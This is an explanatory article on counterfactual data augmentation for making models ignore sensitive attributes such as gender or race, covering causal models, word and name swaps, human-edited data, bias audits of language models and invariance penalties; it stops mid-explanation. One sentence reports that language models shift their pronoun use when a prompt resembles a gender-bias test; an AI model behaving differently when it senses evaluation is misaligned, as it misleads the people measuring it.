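# Generating counterfactual training data by resampling a sensitive attribute

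## How changing one attribute in the training data is meant to make a model ignore it

Counterfactual data augmentation is a technique for training a model to ignore a feature that should not affect its answers. For each training example, a developer generates versions that change this feature but keep everything relevant to the task the same, then trains the model to give all the versions the same answer. The feature is called the sensitive attribute, or A. It may be something that law or ethics protects, such as sex or race, or something that merely happens to correlate with the right answer in the data, such as the background of a photograph or the style of a text. Researchers have used the technique on sentences, tables of personal data, photographs and medical scans, and to train the reward models that score a language model's answers during its training.

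The method is needed because training adjusts a classifier to predict the label Y, the answer it should give, as well as possible, and any association between the sensitive attribute A and Y in the training data helps with that. Such an association is called a spurious correlation if it may not hold where the model is used.

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Most of the résumés used to train the system came from men. Reuters' sources, whose account also appeared in Oman Observer's *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool*, said the system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon edited the programs to make them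 neutral to those terms, but this did not guarantee that they would not sort candidates in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The word "women's" is a proxy for an applicant's sex, a feature correlated closely enough with the attribute to stand in for it. Because of proxies, a developer gains little by deleting the column that holds A. The fairness literature calls this deletion fairness through unawareness, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes its failure to redundant encoding, which means that the remaining features also encode the attribute. A name on a résumé can be enough to reveal it, and so can a browsing history in which no single visit does. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adds ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, which all look neutral.

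In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues tested whether a résumé still reveals a person's sex after its explicit markers are removed. They had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, pairing every profile with the same 40 names so that the men's and women's résumés rested on identical qualifications. Then they removed the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to guess the sex that the name had implied. It was correct for 82.5% of the résumés from GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% from Qwen3-8B, where chance would give 50%. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which was associated with women's names in the output of all three models. The researchers note that a recoverable attribute is a precondition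 for discrimination but doesn't by itself show that discrimination has occurred.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) had language models and vision-language models score synthetic résumés they had built from US population statistics. In 80 of their evaluations, the résumé stated neither sex nor race. In 49 of those, they still found a direct effect, meaning an influence of the attribute on the score that does not pass through qualifications, names or addresses. They attribute this to the models inferring the attribute from the rest of the résumé.

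Deleting the sensitive attribute can make a fair prediction unfair. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the example of an insurer that predicts accidents (Y) from whether a customer drives a red car (X). Aggressive driving (U), which the insurer cannot observe, makes people more likely to have accidents and to prefer red cars. People of a certain race (A) also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, X = αA + U and Y = βU. An insurer that knows both X and A can subtract the part of X explained by race and predict accidents using β(X − αA) = βU, which depends only on aggressive driving. An insurer that deletes A must rely on X alone, so it charges people of that race more because they prefer red cars.

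### Counterfactual versions of an example

To make a model ignore A, then, a developer has to know what A does to the rest of the input. A structural causal model records that knowledge as a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term. The model in Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, is about as simple as such a model can be:

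$$X = f_X(A, C) + U_X, \qquad Y = f_Y(C) + U_Y$$

X is the whole input, such as a résumé. C is the content, the part that is relevant to the label and should stay the same when A changes. The noise terms cover everything else that distinguishes this example, such as an applicant's phrasing.

A and Y can be associated in the data even though A does not appear in the equation for Y. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) distinguish two mechanisms that produce such an association. Under confounding, a shared cause influences both A and Y. Under selection, both A and Y affect which examples enter the data, as when a firm's archive keeps only the files of people whom past managers chose to interview.

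The counterfactual X(a) is what the same example would have been if A had taken the value a, with all else fixed. Kusner and colleagues compute it in three steps, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their toy equation, X = A + U, can illustrate these steps for a person with A = 1 and X = 3.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what the data show. Here U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Action: set the attribute to its new value, A = 0, whatever would normally have determined it.
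3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on A with the noise held fixed. Here X = 0 + 2 = 2.

Usually the observation does not settle the noise, and abduction then yields a probability distribution over its possible values. The counterfactual becomes a distribution too, which Mouli and colleagues write as one integral over all the unobserved variables U:

$$P(X(a)=x' \mid X=x) = \int P(X=x' \mid do(A=a),\, U=u)\; dP(U=u \mid X=x)$$

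The last factor is the abduction, do(A = a) is the action, and the integral is the prediction. Their example shows what goes wrong when a generator oversimplifies the abduction. A product review has a positive tone, and the attribute to change is whether its writer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, so the writer probably did like it, and the opposite version has a negative tone. But a sarcastic reviewer also writes in a positive tone about a product he dislikes, and in a neutral tone about one he likes. A human or machine generator that considers only the most likely kind of writer never produces the neutral version, so the model can still treat neutral reviews differently. The remedy is to sample from all the plausible explanations.

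For images, neural networks carry out the steps. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) uses an encoder and a generator. The encoder E compresses a photograph x and its attributes a into a code that stands for the noise, and the generator G turns a code and a list of attributes back into a photograph. The counterfactual is G(E(x, a), a_c), where a_c is the new list of attributes after the causal model has updated every attribute that depends on the changed one.

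A counterfactual differs from a fresh sample with the desired attribute. Dash and colleagues distinguish three distributions. P(X | A = a) describes inputs that happen to have the value a, along with whatever else tends to accompany it. P(X | do(A = a)) describes inputs after someone has set A to a, which breaks those associations but does not preserve a particular person's face. Only P(X_{A=a} | A = a′, X = x′) describes how one given image x′ would have looked with A = a. The procedures differ in a single step. According to Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, a fresh sample starts from a randomly drawn code, while a counterfactual starts from the code of a real image. Fresh samples can rebalance a data set, but they do not supply pairs that differ only in A, and their labels have to come from the generator's settings, whereas a counterfactual keeps the label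 of a real example.

In the toy equation, someone with A = 1 and X = 3 has U = 2, while someone with A = 0 and X = 3 has U = 3. A predictor that depends on U alone will rightly score these two people differently, even though they have the same X. It will give the first person and that person's counterfactual the same score, because both have U = 2.

With counterfactuals in hand, the goal of the whole method takes one line. A model f has counterfactual invariance, in the definition of Veitch and colleagues, if

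$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \quad \text{for all values } a, a'$$

except perhaps on a set of cases with probability zero. Where A is a protected attribute, they treat this as equivalent to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues had defined for a prediction Ŷ that may itself be random:

$$\Pr\big[\hat{Y}(a)=y \mid x, a\big] = \Pr\big[\hat{Y}(a')=y \mid x, a\big]$$

for every outcome y and every value a′ that A could take, where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction that the person would have received had A been a′. Both sides describe the same observed person, with features x and attribute a, and only the hypothetical value in brackets after Ŷ changes. Kusner and colleagues insist on the individual level for a reason. A rule that treats the groups equally on average could discriminate strongly against half the people in a group and strongly in favour of the other half.

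### Two ways to train on the versions

No data set contains the same applicant as both a man and a woman, so a developer cannot use collected data to see what stays the same when only gender changes. The developer can instead generate the missing versions and use them in training in two ways.

One is to average the loss, the number that training tries to make small, over all the values of A while keeping the label:

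$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[\,\ell(f(x_i(a)),\, y_i)\,\big]$$

Here x_i(a) is the version of example i with attribute a, ℓ is the loss, and q is the distribution from which the developer resamples A, independently of the label. Adding the versions to the training set with their original labels has the same effect in practice as using this formula. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* to evaluate finished classifiers. They mention that q could weight every group equally or match the proportions in the test data or in an outside population.

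The other way leaves the ordinary loss alone and adds a penalty on the difference between the outputs for a pair:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\,\ell(f(x_i),\, y_i) + \lambda\,\big(g(x_i)-g(x_i')\big)^2\,\Big]$$

where x_i′ is a counterfactual of x_i and g is the model's logit, its raw score before conversion into a probability. Dash and colleagues square the difference. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, take its absolute value instead, and draw one random counterfactual per example to save computation. The weight λ sets how much the developer will pay in fit for equal treatment.

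The penalty directly trains the model to give the same output whatever the attribute's value. Averaging only trains it to answer correctly on every version, which a model can do fairly well while being more confident on one version than on the other. But a model that gives everybody the same score would also satisfy the penalty, so the penalty has to be combined with the ordinary loss. Because it compares two outputs and doesn't use Y, the penalty also works on examples without labels.

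### A worked example

Suppose a résumé screener is trained to predict a label Y, which records whether an applicant suits the job. Half of the applicants do, and the sensitive attribute A, here gender, equals Y in 90% of the training cases. The developer has deleted A, but each résumé still contains a proxy p that always equals A, such as the mention of a men's or a women's club. Each résumé also has a content score s that equals Y in 80% of cases, whatever the value of A.

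A rule that uses only the proxy p is right in 90% of the training cases, and a rule that uses only the content score s is right in 80%, so training favours the proxy. If the screener is then used where the correlation is reversed, and A equals Y in only 10% of cases, the proxy rule is right in 10% of them and the content rule is still right in 80%.

Resampling A makes p useless for predicting Y, so only s remains useful. For each example, the developer redraws A at random, with equal chances for both values, regenerates p to match, and leaves s and Y unchanged. Half the examples keep their original value of A and half switch to the other, so p equals Y in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of cases, which is no better than chance.

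Leakage occurs when traces of the original attribute remain in the generated version. Suppose that 30% of the flips leave p unchanged because the generator changes the name but not the club. Among the flipped examples, p then equals Y in 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34% of cases. With the unflipped half still at 90%, p equals Y in 62% of all examples, so training still encourages the model to use p.

In the failure called altered content, the generator also changes something relevant to the label. If 20% of the flips also reverse the content score s, then s equals Y in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of the flipped examples and in 74% of the whole set, so the data understate how well content predicts the label.

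Real classifiers combine their clues, so the last column of the table shows the effect of the content score and p together. It gives the probability that an applicant with a good content score suits the job, as estimated by an ideal classifier trained on each data set. There is one estimate for when p points to the favoured group and another for when it points to the disfavoured group.

| Training data | p alone | s alone | Good s: p favoured / disfavoured |
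|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 97% / 31% |
| A resampled, perfect generator | 50% | 80% | 80% / 80% |
| 30% of flips leave p unchanged | 62% | 80% | 87% / 71% |
| 20% of flips reverse s | 50% | 74% | 72% / 77% |

With leakage, the gap between equally qualified applicants shrinks from 66 percentage points to 16. In the last row, the classifier slightly disfavours the group it used to favour, even though p alone has no predictive value there. This happens because most flips turn an example in which A agreed with Y into one in which it does not, so the spoiled content scores are concentrated where p and Y disagree. A good score is therefore slightly stronger evidence when it comes with the disfavoured value of p.

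### What the method assumes

Keeping the old label is correct only if A does not affect the true label through content that should count. Sex may affect how many years a person has worked, and years of experience are a qualification. A generator that changes the sex and then recomputes the experience produces a candidate with different qualifications, so the old label may no longer fit. Yu and colleagues handle this by dividing the variables between attribute and score into qualifications (education, experience) and proxies (name, address), following a distinction in US employment law. They concede that where to draw the line is a legal and social judgement. In text, changing a single word can change the correct label. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay", which forum users often mean as an insult, with "That's so straight", which they do not. A filter for toxic comments should not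 score the two alike. Veitch and colleagues proved that, even where A is irrelevant to the label, the effect of invariance on accuracy in other settings depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

The causal graph, which shows which variables influence which, also has to be right. Dash and colleagues use a small one for faces in which being young affects grey hair and grey hair affects the picture. Under that graph, changing a face's age means reconsidering its hair colour, while changing its hair leaves its age alone. If hair affected age instead, the reverse would hold. Many image-editing programs use no graph, and Ibrahim and colleagues reserve the name "causal counterfactual" for output that follows one, calling the rest "image counterfactuals". Collecting more data does not remove the need for judgement, since infinitely many sets of equations can fit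 the same observations. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) criticises the whole family of methods for needing a complete causal model, a graph or additional measured variables.

Overlap is the condition that every value of A occurs with every kind of content. The worked example barely satisfied it, since A differed from Y in only one case in ten. If they had always agreed, the data would have contained no résumé from a suitable applicant in the disfavoured group, and a generator could not have learned which parts of a résumé reflect the attribute and which reflect the qualifications. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, state the condition for the simpler procedure of redrawing real examples so that the attributes become independent. Every combination of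 values that the procedure might need must have a nonzero probability in the data.

Finally, the generator has to be accurate, and here a developer can at least measure something.

### Three tests of a generator

Nobody can photograph the same person with a different skin colour, so there is no true counterfactual to compare with a generated one. Monteiro and colleagues instead check for properties that counterfactuals must have in every causal model. They treat the generator as a function F(x, a, a*) that takes an example x, its current attributes a and the desired attributes a*, and returns the counterfactual version of x.

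Effectiveness means that when the attributes of x are changed from a to a*, the attributes measured from the result, F(x, a, a*), should be a*. Composition means that changing nothing returns the input, so F(x, a, a) = x. Reversibility means that undoing a change restores the input, so F(F(x, a, a*), a*, a) = x. Reversibility applies only where the mapping from attributes and noise to inputs is one-to-one, which is hard to establish for real data.

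Composition and reversibility are easy to compute as a distance between two images, and Monteiro and colleagues suggest applying the generator several times in a row so that small distortions add up and become visible. Measuring effectiveness normally requires a second classifier that predicts the attribute from the image. If that classifier learned from the same biased data, it may also rely on a shortcut. For example, a classifier that uses only the name on a résumé will count the change as successful even if the résumé still lists the women's chess club.

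Each score means little on its own. A useless program that returns every image unchanged gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. Good scores on all three are better evidence, but *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) treats them as necessary but not sufficient, and *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) warns against taking them as evidence of causal validity.

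The worked example supports this warning. A generator could reverse the content score of the same fifth of applicants each time it flips their attribute. It would still change A as asked, leave an example alone when no change is requested, and restore the content score when it flips the attribute back. It would therefore pass every test unless someone had listed s among the attributes to check. Its output would even be a correct counterfactual for a world in which sex determines the qualifications of those applicants.

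## Sentences with gender words and names swapped

The simplest generator uses a list of word pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen. A program replaces the listed words in each training sentence with their partners and adds the new sentence to the training set with the original label. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed this method with a list of 124 pairs and called it counterfactual data augmentation. The method implicitly assumes a causal model in which gender affects only the listed words in a sentence.

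### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a classifier is learning to flag reports of side effects, and one training example, labelled "yes", is "Mrs. Rose Clark told her doctor that the pills had made her sick."

1. Title: "Mrs." becomes "Mr."
2. Pronouns: the first "her" becomes "his" and the second becomes "him". To choose correctly, the program needs a tagger, software that labels the grammatical role of each word.
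3. Name: the program has to recognise that "Rose" is a name here and not a flower. It then substitutes a man's name, say James, and keeps the surname.
4. Everything else stays, including the label.

The result is "Mr. James Clark told his doctor that the pills had made him sick", labelled "yes". A list that always changed "her" to "his" would produce "made his sick". It would also fail the reversibility test, because "made him sick" would become "made her sick" and then "made his sick".

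A badly chosen pair changes the sentence's content. Lu and colleagues' list matches bachelor with spinster, governor with matron and manager with manageress. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) object to the last pair because "manager" has become gender-neutral, and the swap perpetuates the idea that a manager is a man. Words such as "uterus" have no partner, so they remain in the swapped sentence and reveal the original gender. Swapping from a list also leaves unlisted gendered words unchanged, which is one reason Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, trained a model to write the swapped sentence instead.

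Lu and colleagues tested their method on coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person or thing. They put job titles into templates such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late", swapped the pronoun, and measured how much this changed the model's score for linking the pronoun to the job. Training on swapped copies reduced the average change across occupations from 3.00 to 1.03 in one model and from 2.95 to 0.93 in another, while accuracy hardly changed. Without the swapped copies, the bias grew during training as the loss fell, as expected if the association between gender and job helps prediction. The true benefit is probably smaller than these figures, though, because the templates test the same pronoun swap that the training copies contain.

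### What a name carries

Lu and colleagues' program did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". It would have copied the sentence about Mrs. Clark unchanged. Hall Maudslay and colleagues noted that this can make the bias worse. If a text calls Tom a successful executive and refers to him as "he", an unchanged copy doubles the evidence linking "he" with "executive".

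To solve this, they also swapped first names, in fixed pairs. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and used an algorithm to match names by both frequency and how strongly they indicate gender. If only frequency counted, the algorithm might pair the fairly neutral Taylor with John, and a man called Taylor would get another man's name. If only the strength of the gender signal counted, it might pair the common James with the rare Sybil. Sybil would then appear mostly in sentences originally written about men and become a new marker of male contexts.

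They also replaced copying with random swapping. The program swaps each whole document with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This is the same resampling as in the worked example about résumés, and it avoids a corpus in which almost every word occurs an even number of times.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the swapped text to train word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it appears. They took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender before the intervention and checked whether these still formed separate male and female clusters. With name swapping and the coin toss, a measure of how cleanly the clusters separated fell by 58% for the Gigaword corpus and by 39% for Wikipedia. But a classifier could still predict which gender a word had been associated with in 88.9% of cases on Wikipedia, so much of the signal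 remained. The researchers did not want to remove all of it, because stereotypically male words such as "engineer" and "car" may be associated with each other for reasons unrelated to gender.

A name also hints at ethnicity and age. Mildred suggests an older woman than Madison does, and pairing names only by frequency and gender can change a person's apparent generation or ethnic group along with their gender. Names are also unreliable signs of gender. Andrea, for example, is usually a man in Italy and a woman in the United States. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) criticises research that treats some names as unambiguous across languages.

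Recent tests of language models try to control for this. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) uses replacement names associated with the patient's racial group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) keeps the surname fixed where possible and changes only the first name. One of the two experiments in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses gender-neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)", so the name never has to change.

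### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing *ingeniero* (a male engineer) to *ingeniera* also requires changing the article and adjectives that agree with it. *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("the German engineer is very skilled") becomes *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*, which differs in four of its six words.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a generator for such languages. It parses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must change with it, and writes those words in their new forms. The inference relies on a Markov random field, a model that gives a probability to each combination of grammatical tags **m** by multiplying scores for pairs of linked words:

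$$P(\mathbf{m}) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi_i\big(m_i,\, m_{h(i)}\big)$$

The product runs over the words of the sentence, and h(i) is the word to which word i is grammatically attached. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor ψ is large when the tags of the two linked words agree, and it also depends on their parts of speech and the type of link. The factor φ is larger when a word keeps its old tag. The most probable combination therefore changes few tags beyond those that agreement requires.

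The generator produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, compared with sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. Most words need no change, however, and it found only about three quarters of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and fewer than two thirds in Hebrew. It had trouble with phrases like "he is an engineer and a writer" because it could not link both nouns to the same person.

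The researchers then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, and compared the probabilities of phrases such as "the good engineer" in the masculine and the feminine. Their method reduced the gap, measured as a log ratio, by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Simply swapping words damaged the grammar. After training on text altered this way, the Spanish model gave the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* a higher probability than the correct *El ingeniero bueno*.

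Grammatical agreement can also invalidate a test. After *Ella es* ("she is"), a model may choose the feminine *ingeniera* ("engineer") only because the grammar requires it. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) therefore leaves both the subject and the occupation blank, and asks models to choose between two grammatical pairs to fill them.

### Swaps that change the right answer

Some swapped sentences are grammatical but should not keep their original label. Young and Matthews tested models on emergency patients and had to leave out pregnancy-related cases and other conditions linked to one sex, because the swapped patient could not exist.

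In filters for toxic comments, a swap can change whether a comment is toxic because of the social context of the words. Garg and colleagues call pairs that deserve different answers asymmetric counterfactuals, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". The original comment can also be the harmless one, as when changing "black power" to "white power" makes a comment more likely to be toxic.

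They reasoned that such pairs would be rarer among non-toxic comments, so they tried penalising differences between swapped versions of those comments only. The restriction did not work, as the average score difference after a swap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, although many of those pairs ought to differ. Training had made the model's internal representations of the identity words, which it used for every comment, nearly alike. When they penalised differences on all comments, the strictest model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. In 27 of these, a swap would have changed the correct label.

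The same experiment compared the two ways of training on swapped versions. On non-toxic comments, the original model's scores changed by 0.140 on average after a swap. Adding swapped copies to the training set reduced this difference only to 0.127, while a strong penalty reduced it to 0.002. The original model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic, compared with 82% with added copies and 14% with the penalty. For identity words outside the training list, however, the penalty reduced the average difference only from 0.091 to 0.076.

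### Edits made by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, took the opposite approach and changed both the content and the label. They paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. In one review, the "worst" scene in a sports movie became the "wildest" and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8.

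This can remove a spurious correlation without anyone naming it in advance. In the original data, the word "horror" was associated with negative reviews. Editors had no reason to change it, so it appeared once with each label and no longer helped predict the label. A word list can only handle attributes that someone thought to include.

A simple linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews classified 80% of original test reviews correctly, but only 51% of the rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it got 84% of the originals and 87% of the rewrites right. Part of that gain may have come from learning the editors' habits, since a classifier could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77% of the time. Accuracy on reviews from other sources is better evidence that the rewrites help. BERT, an early pretrained language model, reached 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on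 originals and rewrites, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of originals. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

Results were worse for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that training on human-edited examples worked no better than training on a similar number of ordinary ones.

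*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why. Suppose a picture shows two children eating, and an editor makes a true description false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The words "two children" now appear with both labels, so they look as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews. But the number of children is part of the content, and a model that learns to ignore it will miss the error in a description that mentions three. Joshi and He proved that, in a simple linear model where the content and the spurious feature are equally strong predictors, editing only some of the content features can be worse than editing none. This happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the content's predictive strength, measured by its squared mean.

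Their experiments showed the same effect. A model trained on 1,400 examples in which editors had only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, but 55.0% on examples in which editors had added or removed a negation. A model trained on as many ordinary examples scored 74.9% on the insertions and 69.3% on the negations. With the number of examples fixed, including more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different data set. But the full range of edits did not help RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model than BERT. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on that data set after training on edited examples and 73.8% after training on ordinary ones.

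The edits also strengthened models' existing use of negation words as a shortcut, because crowd workers often create a contradiction by adding "not". On a test designed to defeat this shortcut, models trained on the edits had an accuracy of 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data. More varied edits are one possible remedy. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites were better training data than human edits.

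### Swaps for testing and training large language models

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used name and pronoun swaps to test finished models. Young and Matthews gave five language models 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on real hospital records. The cases in each pair differed in the patient's gender and first name, and the models rated their urgency on a five-point scale. The swap changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

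Nemotron-3-Super changed its ratings most often, but almost equally in both directions, so changed ratings don't necessarily mean a bias against one gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated urgency 2.15 times as often for female patients as for male patients, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. When the researchers changed the stated gender but not the name, the ratio fell to 1.57 in DeepSeek and the imbalance disappeared in Gemini. A test that changed only the stated gender would therefore have missed Gemini's imbalance.

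The results of other audits also depend heavily on the cue and the task. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one audit in which Black women received the least advantageous advice across 42 prompt templates, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. It also describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of cue could therefore alter the size and even the direction of the measured bias. According to *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models use "they" more often and "he" less often when a prompt resembles a gender-bias test, so an obvious test may make a model look more neutral than it is in ordinary use.

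Swapping still works as a training method. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped pronouns in pretraining documents that mentioned stereotypically male or female professions. In models of two sizes, this narrowed the accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. In a small classification experiment, *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) found that pronoun-swapped copies cut the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7, but also lowered overall accuracy. Copies written by a language model left a gap of 1.9 points.

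For models that write free text, two good answers may differ in every word, so training cannot simply require identical outputs. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compare the answers' quality instead. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. During reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly, they penalise the gap between the average scores of the two sets of answers:

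$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

Here μ and μ′ are the expected scores for the two versions of the prompt. A reward model's scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale, so one variant uses a rule-based swap to make the comparison fair. It rewrites the answers about a male patient to be about a woman, scores them under the female prompt alongside the answers originally written for that prompt, and then does the same in reverse.

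Ordinary reinforcement learning had improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The new methods reduced those differences while preserving overall quality. Demir and colleagues first labelled each pair by whether race or gender mattered to the correct answer, and applied the penalty only where it did not. On prompts where it did matter, the trained models still adapted their answers to the person.

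## Product reviews: when ignoring an attribute improves predictions and when it does not

Many online shops let readers vote on whether a product review was helpful, and a shop can train a model to predict those votes from the text. A complaint can help a buyer as much as praise does, so the shop may want the prediction to ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. But the model may change its prediction when someone edits "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!". Here the sensitive attribute A is the review's sentiment, and the label Y is whether readers found the review helpful.

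Veitch and colleagues compare this task with predicting how many stars a reviewer gave a film while ignoring the film's genre. Changing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, to "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances, should not change the predicted rating. The two tasks differ in the direction of cause and effect. Readers vote on a product review because of its text, so predicting the votes from the text is causal prediction, from cause to effect. A film reviewer forms an opinion and then writes a text to explain it, so predicting the stars from the text is anti-causal prediction, from effect to cause.

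It is hard to write a program that reverses the sentiment of any review, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a way to train an invariant model without counterfactual versions. They found that what invariance implies about ordinary data depends on the causal direction.

### Three parts of a text

They divide the text X into three parts according to what each part causes and what causes it:

- $X_A^\perp$ is the part that the attribute does not influence. In a shoe review, this might be the information about sizes.
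- $X_Y^\perp$ is the part that has no causal link to the label, such as the choice between "great" and "bad".
- $X_{A\wedge Y}$ is the part that has causal links to both. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

The division matters because a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on $X_A^\perp$. No one needs to specify which words belong to which part.

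In both causal graphs, arrows run from A to $X_Y^\perp$ and to $X_{A\wedge Y}$, because sentiment or genre shapes the text. The graphs differ in the arrows that touch the label:

$$\text{Text causes label:}\quad X_A^\perp \to Y,\qquad A \to X_{A\wedge Y} \to Y$$

$$\text{Label causes text:}\quad Y \to X_A^\perp,\qquad A \to X_{A\wedge Y} \leftarrow Y$$

In each graph, a dashed line between A and Y also marks an association due to confounding or selection. Confounding occurs, for example, if books get more positive reviews than clothes and book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily, so that positive reviews have more votes. For selection, suppose a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies attract that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the data will then have unusually high ratings. Words like "great" in the first example and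 "haunted" in the second help a model predict the label in the training data, although they have no causal link to it.

### What invariance implies in each graph

Veitch and colleagues proved that any counterfactually invariant model f satisfies a condition that developers can check in ordinary data. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same value of".

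- If the label causes the text, then $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$.
- If the text causes the label and the association comes from confounding alone, then $f(X) \perp A$.
- If the text causes the label and the association comes from selection alone, then $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$, provided that the association is "purely spurious".

An association is purely spurious if $Y \perp X \mid X_A^\perp, A$. That is, given the attribute and the part of the text it does not influence, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label. This condition rules out cases where an enthusiastic reviewer adds detail that makes the review more helpful.

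The conditions follow from the graphs because an invariant model uses only $X_A^\perp$. In the film graph, genre is associated with the rating, and the rating influences the words of praise, so genre and praise are associated. Comparing only films with the same rating removes that association. In the helpfulness graph, sentiment and $X_A^\perp$ are independent, but both are associated with votes, so comparing only reviews with the same votes can make them dependent.

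In the first of two made-up examples, half of all product reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment. A brief negative review has a 10% chance of being labelled "helpful". Detail adds 40 percentage points. Positive sentiment adds another 40, because positive reviews are mostly about books and book buyers vote generously. A model that is invariant to sentiment labels the detailed reviews helpful and the brief ones unhelpful.

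Suppose 80% of reviews of romantic comedies are favourable, compared with 20% for horror films. Words of praise appear in 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones in both genres. A model that is invariant to genre labels a review favourable if it contains words of praise.

| Task | Group | Model says "yes", all reviews | Model says "yes", reviews truly labelled "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
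| Helpfulness | Positive sentiment | 50% | 64% |
| Helpfulness | Negative sentiment | 50% | 83% |
| Film rating | Romantic comedy | 74% | 90% |
| Film rating | Horror | 26% | 90% |

Both models ignore the attribute completely. The helpfulness model has equal rates across all reviews but unequal rates among the helpful ones, and the film model shows the opposite pattern.

### Penalties that match the graph

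To train a model towards invariance, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The marginal penalty compares the model's outputs for the two values of A:

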